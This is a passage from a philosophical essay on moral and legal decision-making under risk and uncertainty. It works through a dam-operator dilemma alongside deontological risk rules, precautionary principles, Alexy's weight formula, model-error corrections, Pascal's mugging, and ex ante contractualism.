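Suppose opening the gates would flood the control room, giving the operator a 50% chance of drowning. If the dam has a 3% chance of bursting, opening the gates scores −200 and leaving them shut scores −300. The difference is only 100, and we would probably not blame her for refusing to risk her life. If the dam is certain to burst, the difference is 9,800, and the same risk might no longer excuse her refusal. Whether a cost is unreasonable depends on how much good bearing it would do, so COST requires a second judgement of proportionality, which weighs the operator's interests against everyone else's.

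The exception for benefits to the agent permits generosity. Someone may give a stranger the last place in a lifeboat even if taking it herself would be slightly better, as long as the only reason it would be better is that she would benefit.

COST has to compare acts both by their moral support and by their cost to the agent, because a single ranking cannot represent what deontologists want to permit. In an example from Tenenbaum that many of them accept, you may give up a dinner to save one person, and you may go to dinner instead of saving two people, but you may not save one person instead of two. If permissible choices showed which options were at least as good as others, the first two judgements would make saving one at least as good as saving two, which contradicts the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* likewise treats non-consequentialist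 considerations as one of the main challenges to applying expected utility straightforwardly in ethics.

Lazar and Peter Graham argue that even this rule is too demanding when the better act is a lesser evil. Suppose a bystander can divert a trolley from five people to one at no loss to himself. Diverting it is better and neither exception applies, so COST requires him to do it. Lazar and Graham tentatively defend the common view that he may divert the trolley but need not, and conclude that deontological decision theory needs a further change.

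Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's gap between permitted and required acts could provide another exception. With the tenfold margin and their illustrative factor of five, the operator may choose whether to open the gates if the chance of a burst is between 2% and 10%, and must open them if it is higher. The rule would then need another number that nobody has shown how to derive.

### Whether to multiply at all

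Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply values by probabilities, though he accepts that the size of a risk can matter. In his main example, a driver could deliver his load faster by crossing farmland where children sometimes run about, too small for him to see from his truck. Crossing to sell wheat is wrong. During the school holidays, when more children are likely to be there, Tenenbaum thinks crossing is wrong even if the truck is carrying food to a famine. During the harvest, strict rules keep the children away, and the driver may be required to cross with the food. A worse famine can only strengthen that requirement.

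Multiplying harms and benefits by their probabilities can explain all of these judgements, but Tenenbaum argues that the judgements show only that a greater chance of doing harm never makes an act easier to justify, and that a greater chance of doing good never makes it harder.

His basic objection is about what the product is meant to measure. A consequentialist wants to bring about as much of some value as possible, so the expected amount of that value is a sensible guide. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, the aim is not to minimise the world's total disrespect. Someone who takes a 10% risk of saying something false does not obviously show a tenth of the disrespect that a liar does.

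Tenenbaum also gives a case in which small differences in probability seem not to matter. Three people are drowning in one bay and three in another. A man in a boat can reach only one bay, with a 98% chance of arriving in time if he goes right and 97% if he goes left. Tenenbaum thinks the man may toss a coin to give each group a fair chance, even with 20 people in each bay. But the expected number of lives saved is slightly higher if he goes right, and the difference grows with the number of people. Treating nearly equal expected numbers as equal would permit the coin toss, but Tenenbaum objects that it might also permit someone to save 10,100 people when they could certainly have saved 10,200.

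Tenenbaum proposes that killing someone, seriously endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules for each. One rule might forbid killing, while another allows a person to endanger someone's life only to secure a very significant good. The boundaries between these kinds of act are vague. If a bystander is running towards your line of fire, aiming a millimetre further away from her makes you slightly less likely to hit her, but Tenenbaum doubts that one millimetre could make a forbidden shot permissible.

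This approach also gives a simple account of why we should gather information. If you are cooking for a guest who may be vegetarian, you ask her rather than multiplying the wrong of serving her meat by the probability that she avoids it. In ordinary cases we can find out what we need to know, and someone who negligently fails to do so has no excuse. Similarly, a soldier who is unsure whether the person beside a terrorist is a bodyguard or a passer-by should check before shooting.

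The dam operator, however, cannot find out whether the dam will hold, and Tenenbaum's categories are of little help to her. Opening the gates is an act of killing, while leaving them shut exposes the town to a danger she did not create. To decide whether a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths is serious enough to justify killing 20 people, she still has to compare the size of the danger with the size of the harm, and the category of endangering provides no method for doing so.

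Tenenbaum's boating case also becomes less convincing with very large numbers. If 10,000 people are drowning in each bay, going right instead of left saves 100 more people on average. Tossing a coin would still give both groups a fair chance, but it would save 50 fewer people on average than going right, and anyone defending it would have to explain why fairness justified that loss. He seems right that multiplication does not explain why killing or lying is wrong, but that is compatible with using it to choose between dangers when the numbers at stake are very different.

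### How sure an attacker must be

In the law of war, Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, is not making an effective contribution to military action. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues that not every doubt can trigger them, because states have always accepted that forces may sometimes attack when they are not completely sure.

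Schmitt and Schauss argue that how certain an attacker must be depends on the situation. Lawyers often treat the required certainty as a fixed threshold, but Schmitt and Schauss think this fits neither how armed forces choose targets nor the purpose of the rules, which is to balance humanitarian considerations against military necessity. They express the relationship between the relevant factors in formulae but warn against using these to calculate an answer, and they leave it to the "reasonable" commander to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

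Their examples show that a commander may have several separate doubts. A man digging beside a road might be planting a bomb or doing something harmless. Someone carrying a gun towards an insurgent camp might be a fighter, or might be armed against bandits. A commander may also be certain that a remote bridge is a route for enemy troops, but unsure whether destroying it would make any real difference to their operations.

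The calculation about the murderer's twin supports requiring less certainty as the harm from holding back increases, and more as the harm from a mistaken attack increases. The evidence against the man by the road should be stronger if he would kill one soldier than if he would kill 40, and stronger still if attacking him would endanger nearby civilians. A fixed threshold of 91% would suit the resident alone in his house but would be too strict if four people were inside.

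The same calculation becomes alarming when the stakes are high. Suppose a man walking towards a stadium may be carrying a bomb that will kill 1,000 people unless a guard shoots him. With the tenfold margin, the guard may shoot if

1,000p > 10 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p exceeds about 1%. At that level, guards would kill roughly 99 innocent people for every bomber they stopped. On average they would still save more than ten lives for each innocent person they killed, but few people would accept such a policy. Fewer still would accept it if the guards who benefited from it also estimated the size of the bomb.

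Some delegates who negotiated the Protocol wanted a sharper presumption of civilian status that soldiers could understand more easily. A fixed minimum of certainty would provide one and stop commanders from justifying weak evidence by exaggerating what was at stake. But it would also be arbitrary, as Ellis thinks all thresholds are. If the minimum were 50%, the guard would have to let a man who was 49% likely to be a bomber walk into the stadium.

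## Weighing harms whose probabilities are unknown or tiny

The guard at the stadium could calculate when to shoot because he knew how likely the man was to be a bomber. The dam operator may face deep uncertainty. Suppose her engineers put p, the chance of a burst, anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Keeping the gates shut means between 10 and 500 expected deaths, against 20 certain deaths if she opens them. At the bottom of the range, opening the gates kills twice as many people as it is expected to save. At the top, it is expected to save 25 people for each one it kills, well over the tenfold margin.

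Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this "bounded uncertainty". In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, which people can measure, from uncertainties, which they can't. Milton Friedman and other economists rejected the distinction because people's choices reveal which probabilities they are using. If the operator applies the tenfold margin and opens the gates, we can infer that she puts p above 2%. Sunstein replies that we could infer probabilities from his dogs' behaviour in the same way. The operator may have no evidence for the probability her choice implies, so she still needs a rule for dealing with the whole range.

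### Averages, worst cases and agreement

She could average the estimates. The midpoint of the range is 2.55%, or 255 expected deaths, which is enough to satisfy the tenfold margin. But if the engineers had stated the same range as odds, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the midpoint would be 1 in 510, or 19.6 expected deaths, fewer than opening the gates would cause. Both calculations give the two ends of the range equal weight, yet they lead to opposite decisions. Sunstein calls the principle behind equal weighting "essentially arbitrary", because having no reason to think one probability more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. An average would mean more if the engineers had track records that showed whose estimates to trust.

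Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, opening the gates kills 20 people and keeping them shut kills 10,000, so the operator opens them. She would have to do so even if every engineer put the chance of a burst below one in a billion. A milder version compares the options' worst expected results within the range of estimates, so the decision here depends on the most pessimistic engineer's estimate. On that estimate, keeping the gates shut means 500 expected deaths, more than the 20 from opening them, or the 200 after applying the tenfold margin. She therefore still opens them, but she would keep them shut if the highest estimate were 0.1%.

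Even rules designed for missing probabilities can disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the possible results are:

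| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome, −12, is better than the worst outcome of adding iron, −17. Minimax regret, another cautious rule for such cases, recommends the choice that could fall least short of the best one available in the circumstances. Adding iron falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule recommends adding iron.

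A more modest approach is to act only when the whole range supports the same choice. Sunstein describes a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting even at the lowest estimate. This approach doesn't settle the operator's choice, because her range includes values on both sides of the 2% threshold. But someone with a multiplier of 50 would have a threshold of 10% and could keep the gates shut without resolving the engineers' dispute.

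When some estimates in the range would justify opening the gates and others would not, this rule needs a default. The constraint against killing suggests that the operator should keep the gates shut unless she can justify opening them. But under that default, the most optimistic engineer's estimate is enough to keep them shut, which may leave the town facing 500 expected deaths.

The operator could also wait for an inspection. If the inspection narrowed the range to between 3% and 5%, every estimate would satisfy the tenfold margin. Guidance for American regulators that was in force until 2023 recommended considering delay when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs. As Sunstein points out, the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes it hard to calculate whether delay is worthwhile.

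### Precaution

The precautionary principle is an alternative to calculating. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, people should take precautions even if the causes are not fully established, and those who propose an activity bear the burden of proof.

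Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions like Rio's as sensible but objects that strong versions forbid every option, because precautions create dangers of their own. At the dam, a strong version of the principle forbids both opening the gates, which endangers the valley, and keeping them shut, which endangers the town.

Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had argued that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

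1. the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities;
2. they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
4. the outcomes they consider are realistic.

In his example, you choose between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot, and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

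The dam case doesn't meet these conditions. A burst is a realistic and terrible possibility, but the minimum that maximin guarantees is 20 deaths, and rejecting maximin could save those 20 people. Nobody could say that the operator should care little about that gain. The same problem arises with any precaution that needs a lesser-evil justification, so Gardiner's principle is better suited to precautions that sacrifice only money or convenience.

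Even when Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are met, Sunstein thinks the principle may be trivial. A society that could remove a catastrophic danger of unknown probability for almost nothing would obviously do so, and the disputes are about precautions that cost a lot. Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions because the global economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that following maximin would raise energy prices sharply and increase poverty, so the second condition fails. Jonathan Aldred offers a stronger reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading makes the principle far from trivial, but it requires a judgement about the size of harms, which maximin seemed to avoid.

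Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when probabilities are truly unknown, because it assumes that the decision-maker has probabilities and is ignoring them. The objection is stronger when the probability is known to fall within a range. If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin regardless of what must be given up would be hard to defend.

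The dispute is partly about why worst cases deserve special attention. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown probabilities, while *risk avoidance* means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for precaution. On that view, the operator would still have a reason for caution even if the engineers agreed on a probability.

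Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a version of the precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. He appeals to the difference between risk and uncertainty, and argues that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and that politicians postpone precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In 2024 he suggested asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by preventing it. In the dam example, the worst case is 500 times worse than the alternative, and preventing it means 20 deaths. With answers to these questions, we can make a rough proportionality judgement without probabilities. Under Gregory Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, from the debate about nuclear deterrence, we would instead choose the option that makes disaster least likely.

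Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) answers the charge of paralysis by requiring precautions to be proportionate, in an unusual sense that has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it, and efficient, meaning that we should prefer a less burdensome precaution if it would work as well. Efficiency is close to necessity, while consistency addresses Sunstein's objection. A rule against any plausible chance of 20 deaths forbids both of the operator's options, so it cannot justify opening the gates, but a rule against any plausible chance of 1,000 deaths can, because it forbids only keeping them shut.

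Steel's test prevents paralysis, but it works here only because of the figure of 1,000. Under that rule, the operator would have to open the gates whenever a burst was plausible, even if doing so drowned 900 people. Consistency is therefore a much weaker requirement than ordinary proportionality.

### Demanding better evidence for graver harms

Precautionary principles permit action on incomplete evidence, but constitutional law can require more evidence when the action would seriously restrict someone's rights. Courts in Germany and many other countries ask whether a restriction on a right is proportionate to its purpose. *Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) describes two laws that govern the final weighing. The first compares how seriously a measure interferes with a right and how much harm would follow without the measure. The second requires the factual premises to be more certain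 when the interference is more serious.

He combines them in a formula for the weight of the restricted right compared with the opposing interest:

weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The subscript 1 refers to the right and 2 to the opposing interest. I is the seriousness of the interference, with the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. W is the general importance of each principle, apart from the case at hand. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, with the value 1 if they are certain or reliable, 1/2 if plausible, and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails.

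Alexy applies the formula to a German judgment that upheld a ban on cannabis. The ban was certain to restrict people's liberty, but the court found it only plausible that the ban was needed to protect public health. If liberty and public health are equally important in general, W cancels out. Even a serious danger to health would then count for only 4 × 1/2 = 2. A serious restriction of liberty would count for 4, so the formula would give 4/2 = 2 and the ban would be unconstitutional. The court could therefore uphold the ban only if it regarded the restriction as no worse than moderate.

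At the dam, drowning 20 people is a serious interference and certain to happen, so it counts for 4. The danger to the town is serious but only plausible, so it counts for 2, and the gates must stay shut. But this scale puts 20 deaths and 10,000 deaths in the same class. Alexy also allows a nine-step scale with values that double from 1 to 256. If 20 deaths counted for 64 and 10,000 for 256, the ratio would be 64 / (256 × 1/2) = 1/2, and the operator could open the gates. Alexy warns that the numbers only illustrate the structure of a legal argument, and in this case changing the scale changes the verdict.

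Alexy's second law, which concerns evidence, is more useful than the arithmetic, because the reliability of an estimate is different from the probability it gives. Suppose one estimate of 3% comes from records of 1,000 similar dams and another is a single engineer's guess. Both imply 300 expected deaths, so counting expected deaths alone would treat them alike. The second law could permit the operator to flood the valley on the basis of the records but not the guess. The people in the valley can reasonably demand more than a guess before someone kills them. The people in the town, however, could reply that they are not to blame for the lack of records and may be in just as much danger.

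The formula is also unsuitable for remote dangers. It has no separate term for probability, and weak evidence never reduces an interest's weight by more than three quarters, so a catastrophe that is merely not evidently impossible keeps a quarter of its weight.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A precise estimate can be unreliable too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of a risk gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

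P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The figure in the safety report is P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it does.

Suppose a computer model puts the chance that the dam will burst at one in a million, which is only 0.01 expected deaths. Suppose also that one such model in 20 has a serious flaw, and that when the model is flawed the dam has a 10% chance of bursting. Then

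P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The chance of a burst is about 0.5%, which means 50 expected deaths. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model had given 3%, the same correction for model error would raise the chance only to about 3.4%. The correction therefore matters most when the calculated risk is very small.

Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They think flawed arguments are more common than one in a thousand. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones,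 and many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedicine may not be a good guide to physics, but physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

Ord and colleagues argue that an error is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than the report's figure than lower, because when the figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Independent checks reduce the danger. If a second model of the dam agreed with the first and also had a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 400, provided that their errors were unrelated. Assuming the same 10% chance of a burst if both were wrong, the expected deaths would fall from 50 to about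 2.5.

Ord and colleagues used their formula to examine fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis of an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion a year, but the argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make it about 0.3% likely to be flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to do the calculation would be on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they estimated an even smaller risk.

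For the larger collider at CERN, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. His published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability but used several arguments, each designed to hold if the earlier ones failed. Those arguments are a better reason for confidence than a probability that small, which no human reasoning could support.

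The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this is for a collider. They calculate that even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be less than 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They consider such a low value unjustified without further argument. But a flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger, and a physicist could reasonably choose a much lower value, so the formula doesn't remove the uncertainty about the risk.

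### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists working on the American bomb considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that most of them thought it would not, and that three were assigned to study the question. They concluded in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström treats the report's warning as evidence of what the physicists did not know before the test, although the report is dated 1946.

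The formula gives a rough estimate of the risk they were taking. Suppose the argument ruled out ignition completely if it was sound, but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it was flawed, the chance of ignition was one in a thousand. The overall risk of ignition would then be one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths among them would be about 2,300. These probabilities are invented, but a flaw was plausible, since scientists at the same laboratory later miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test by overlooking a nuclear reaction.

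Someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war by even a few weeks could have thought 2,300 expected deaths proportionate. If the chance of ignition given a flaw were one in ten, the figure would be 230,000, and the same person might have hesitated. In either case, more checking would have been a less harmful way to reach the same goal, unless the delay itself caused many deaths. The test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that does not show it was permissible on the evidence available beforehand.

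### Tiny chances of vast harm

The one-in-a-million figure came from a question about real nuclear reactions, but other tiny probabilities have no such basis. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward, or threatens an astronomically large harm, to make refusing look like a bad bet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that larger possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, and it raises the puzzle as an objection to this principle. If tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed disaster could rule out almost any action. The paper replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster, though they vary widely, are far from tiny.

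Suppose a caller tells the dam operator that he will kill a vast number of people in another galaxy unless she floods the valley. She thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10²⁰. With the tenfold margin, preventing more than 200 expected deaths would justify drowning 20 people. He therefore needs to threaten more than 2 × 10²² people, and a larger margin would only raise that number.

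Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous as dropping it, so the expected losses balance out. The operator can say the same about the caller, who might be just as likely to kill those people if she obeys. This is a good reply to invented threats, but it doesn't help when the evidence favours one side even slightly.

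*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a harder version. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of an enormously long life, and you die that night.

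Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises with harms. Twenty certain deaths seem less bad than a 0.999 probability of 200 deaths, which seems less bad than a 0.999² probability of 2,000 deaths. Continued far enough, this series implies that the operator should drown the 20 people to eliminate a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginable number of deaths.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, proves that any theory for comparing uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vastly better. It may be *timid*, sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

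Hayden Wilkinson has defended something very close to recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. The main argument for it is that the alternatives look worse. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would seem clearly better if 99% of the winning tickets saved 10,000 lives and the other 1% saved 999. A further change raises the larger prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the smaller one to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, even though every change seemed to improve it.

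Timidity also needs an explanation, and each of those that Beckstead and Thomas consider has a cost:

- **A limit on value.** If value has an upper limit, the good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to it. Greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty might be trivial because many good things once happened in distant galaxies. A lower limit on how bad things can get is even less plausible, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.
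- **Attitudes to risk.** Extreme risk aversion can explain why someone refuses the devil's offers, at least on the standard theory. For harms, however, it takes extreme risk seeking to avoid recklessness. Someone who is especially cautious about disasters therefore has more reason to drown the valley for a tiny chance of preventing one.
- **Ignoring small probabilities.** In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. But any outcome becomes improbable when we describe it in enough detail. A flood that kills exactly 9,412 people may fall below the threshold, as may every other exact number, although a flood of some kind is likely.

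A better version of Bernoulli's idea is to ignore an extreme outcome, except to break ties, only if the combined chance of all outcomes at least that extreme is below the threshold. This avoids the problem of detailed descriptions, but Beckstead and Thomas think it still leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

Recklessness has problems beyond what it implies about the valley. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward. They also argue that if we handle doubts about which theory is right by maximising expected utility, giving recklessness any credence makes us reckless. The operator might then have to obey the caller even if she were nearly certain that she should ignore him.

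*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats decision theory as an optional tool that people may set aside when it leads to paradox, as it does when values are huge. This would excuse the operator from obeying the caller, but she would still need to know when the tool stops working. Häggström faces that problem when he considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. He thinks the expected toll of 8,000 deaths deserves very serious weight, but he is not prepared to call such a risk forbidden because of that calculation alone.

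Ignoring the caller is easier to justify than ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that the dam will burst, because no evidence supports the caller's story, whereas a burst has a known mechanism that engineers can investigate. Model error also makes any cut-off harder to use. An operator who ignores chances below one in a million must first show that a burst is that unlikely. If her calculation has a 1% chance of being flawed, she can show this only if the chance of a burst would be below about one in 10,000 even if the calculation is flawed.

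## Who bears the risk and whether they have agreed to it

A total of expected deaths leaves out who is harmed for whose safety, even when everyone knows the odds and the chance of disaster is far from tiny. If the dam operator opens the gates, the water will certainly drown the 20 people in the side valley, whom a burst would never have reached. All of the benefit goes to the 10,000 people in the town.

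Suppose instead that there is no side valley, and that opening the gates sends the water through the town's own low streets. It will certainly drown 20 of the 10,000 residents, but nobody can tell which 20. If the chance of a burst is 1%, the totals match the original case, with 20 expected deaths if the gates are open and 100 if they are shut. Each person's chance of dying is very different:

| | Gates open | Gates shut |
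|---|---|---|
| Valley resident, original case | 100% | 0% |
| Town resident, original case | 0% | 1% |
| Town resident, new case | 0.2% | 1% |

In the new case, opening the gates cuts every resident's risk by four fifths, so each has a self-interested reason to want it. The tenfold margin would still forbid it, because 100 is less than 10 × 20, but refusing does not seem to protect anyone. This fits McMahan's suggestion that a benefit need not exceed a harm by the usual margin when the same people receive both. In the original case, the margin protects people who would lose everything for the sake of others.

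### Complaints before and after the harm

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is right depends on whether we can justify it to each person. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that an act is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Under this theory, we compare individuals' complaints one at a time and never add them together, so we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from headaches.

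The theory needs an account of how strong someone's complaint is when they face only a risk. The *ex post* version assigns the people who will end up harmed, whoever they are, the complaint of someone who suffers that harm. The *ex ante* version, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, bases each person's complaint on their prospects before the act and discounts it by the improbability of the harm.

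Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom the doctors can already name.

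Vaccine 2 is expected to cause about 1,000 deaths, the same number as vaccine 3. On the ex post version, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so vaccine 1 is better than either of the others. On the ex ante version, each child's complaint against vaccine 2 is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, so vaccine 2 is better than vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 is better than vaccine 3.

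Frick argues mainly from what we would choose for a single child. In Rüger's numbers, full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so choosing vaccine 1 would give every child a worse prospect for no particular person's sake.

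The ex post version also seems to forbid ordinary public health measures. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, when the vaccine gives each child a one-in-a-million chance of death. Every child has good reason to accept the vaccine, but about 100 will die from it. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine was not in fact in the interests of the children who die, and their actual interests may matter more than their prospects.

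### Knowing who the victims are

Under the ex ante version, much depends on whether we can identify the victims. Rüger changes the vaccine example so that doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom vaccine 3 will fail, but a computer fault has destroyed the names. Vaccine 3 is still certain to fail for those children, but each child now has only a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so vaccine 3 becomes as acceptable as vaccine 2.

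His main objection uses a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must decide whether he shoots at those 25 or at the last one, and if you refuse he will kill everyone. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but the splinters would leave the hostages slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. The person in the last box would die. If you can see that Zeta is in that box, contractualism tells you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the last box, and the value of each choice to each hostage is:

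- shooting at the 25 boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52
- shooting at the last box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

Under the ex ante version, you should therefore let the person in the last box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should matter. He also thinks the result lets many small harms outweigh a death, a trade-off contractualists had set out to avoid.

A defender could reply that all 26 hostages would have asked for that choice, just as the children's guardians would have asked for vaccine 2. The objection is stronger when it is easy to find out who would die. In the case where the water runs through the town, suppose the operator has a drainage map that shows which 20 people would drown. If she reads it, those 20 have complaints against certain death and she must keep the gates shut, but if she doesn't read it, she may open them. Frick allows for unidentified victims when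 identifying them would be very expensive, which suggests that the operator would have to read a map she already has. It would still be strange if opening the gates became wrong because she had read the map.

In the original dam case, the ex ante version gives the valley far too much protection. A valley resident who will certainly drown has a stronger complaint than any town resident whose death is less than certain. The gates would therefore have to stay shut even if a burst were 99% likely, with 9,900 expected deaths. The complaints would be equal only if a burst were certain, and Scanlon would then break the tie in favor of the larger group.

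Frick accepts that his theory can go too far. In one case, a mine can spend its money either on rescuing a trapped miner, Jones, or on cutting every other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the safety work would save two lives on average, and Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000, it would save 20, and he thinks that at some number around this size we should let Jones die, because far more lives would otherwise be lost. He therefore adds a separate reason to promote people's well-being.

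Rüger objects that contractualists of either kind could add such a reason whenever their theory gave an unwelcome answer. Adding one would not help with the glass boxes either, since sparing 25 people a loss of 0.5 each adds up to 12.5, more than the 10 that the dead hostage loses. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) concludes more modestly and, it seems, rightly, that ex ante contractualism may not provide a whole ethics of risk but does identify considerations that any such ethics must include.

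### Which complaints may be added up

Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgements with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the relevant claims for each option, weighted by their strength, and choose the option with the larger total. Philosophers call views of this kind limited or partial aggregation.

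Voorhoeve's test of relevance is based on how much concern people may have for themselves. As Curran (2025) frames it in *Longtermism and aggregation*, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if you may let a stranger suffer the larger harm rather than suffer the smaller one yourself. Losing your legs is relevant to a death because you may refuse to give them up to save a stranger's life, but a headache is irrelevant because you may not refuse to suffer one for the same purpose.

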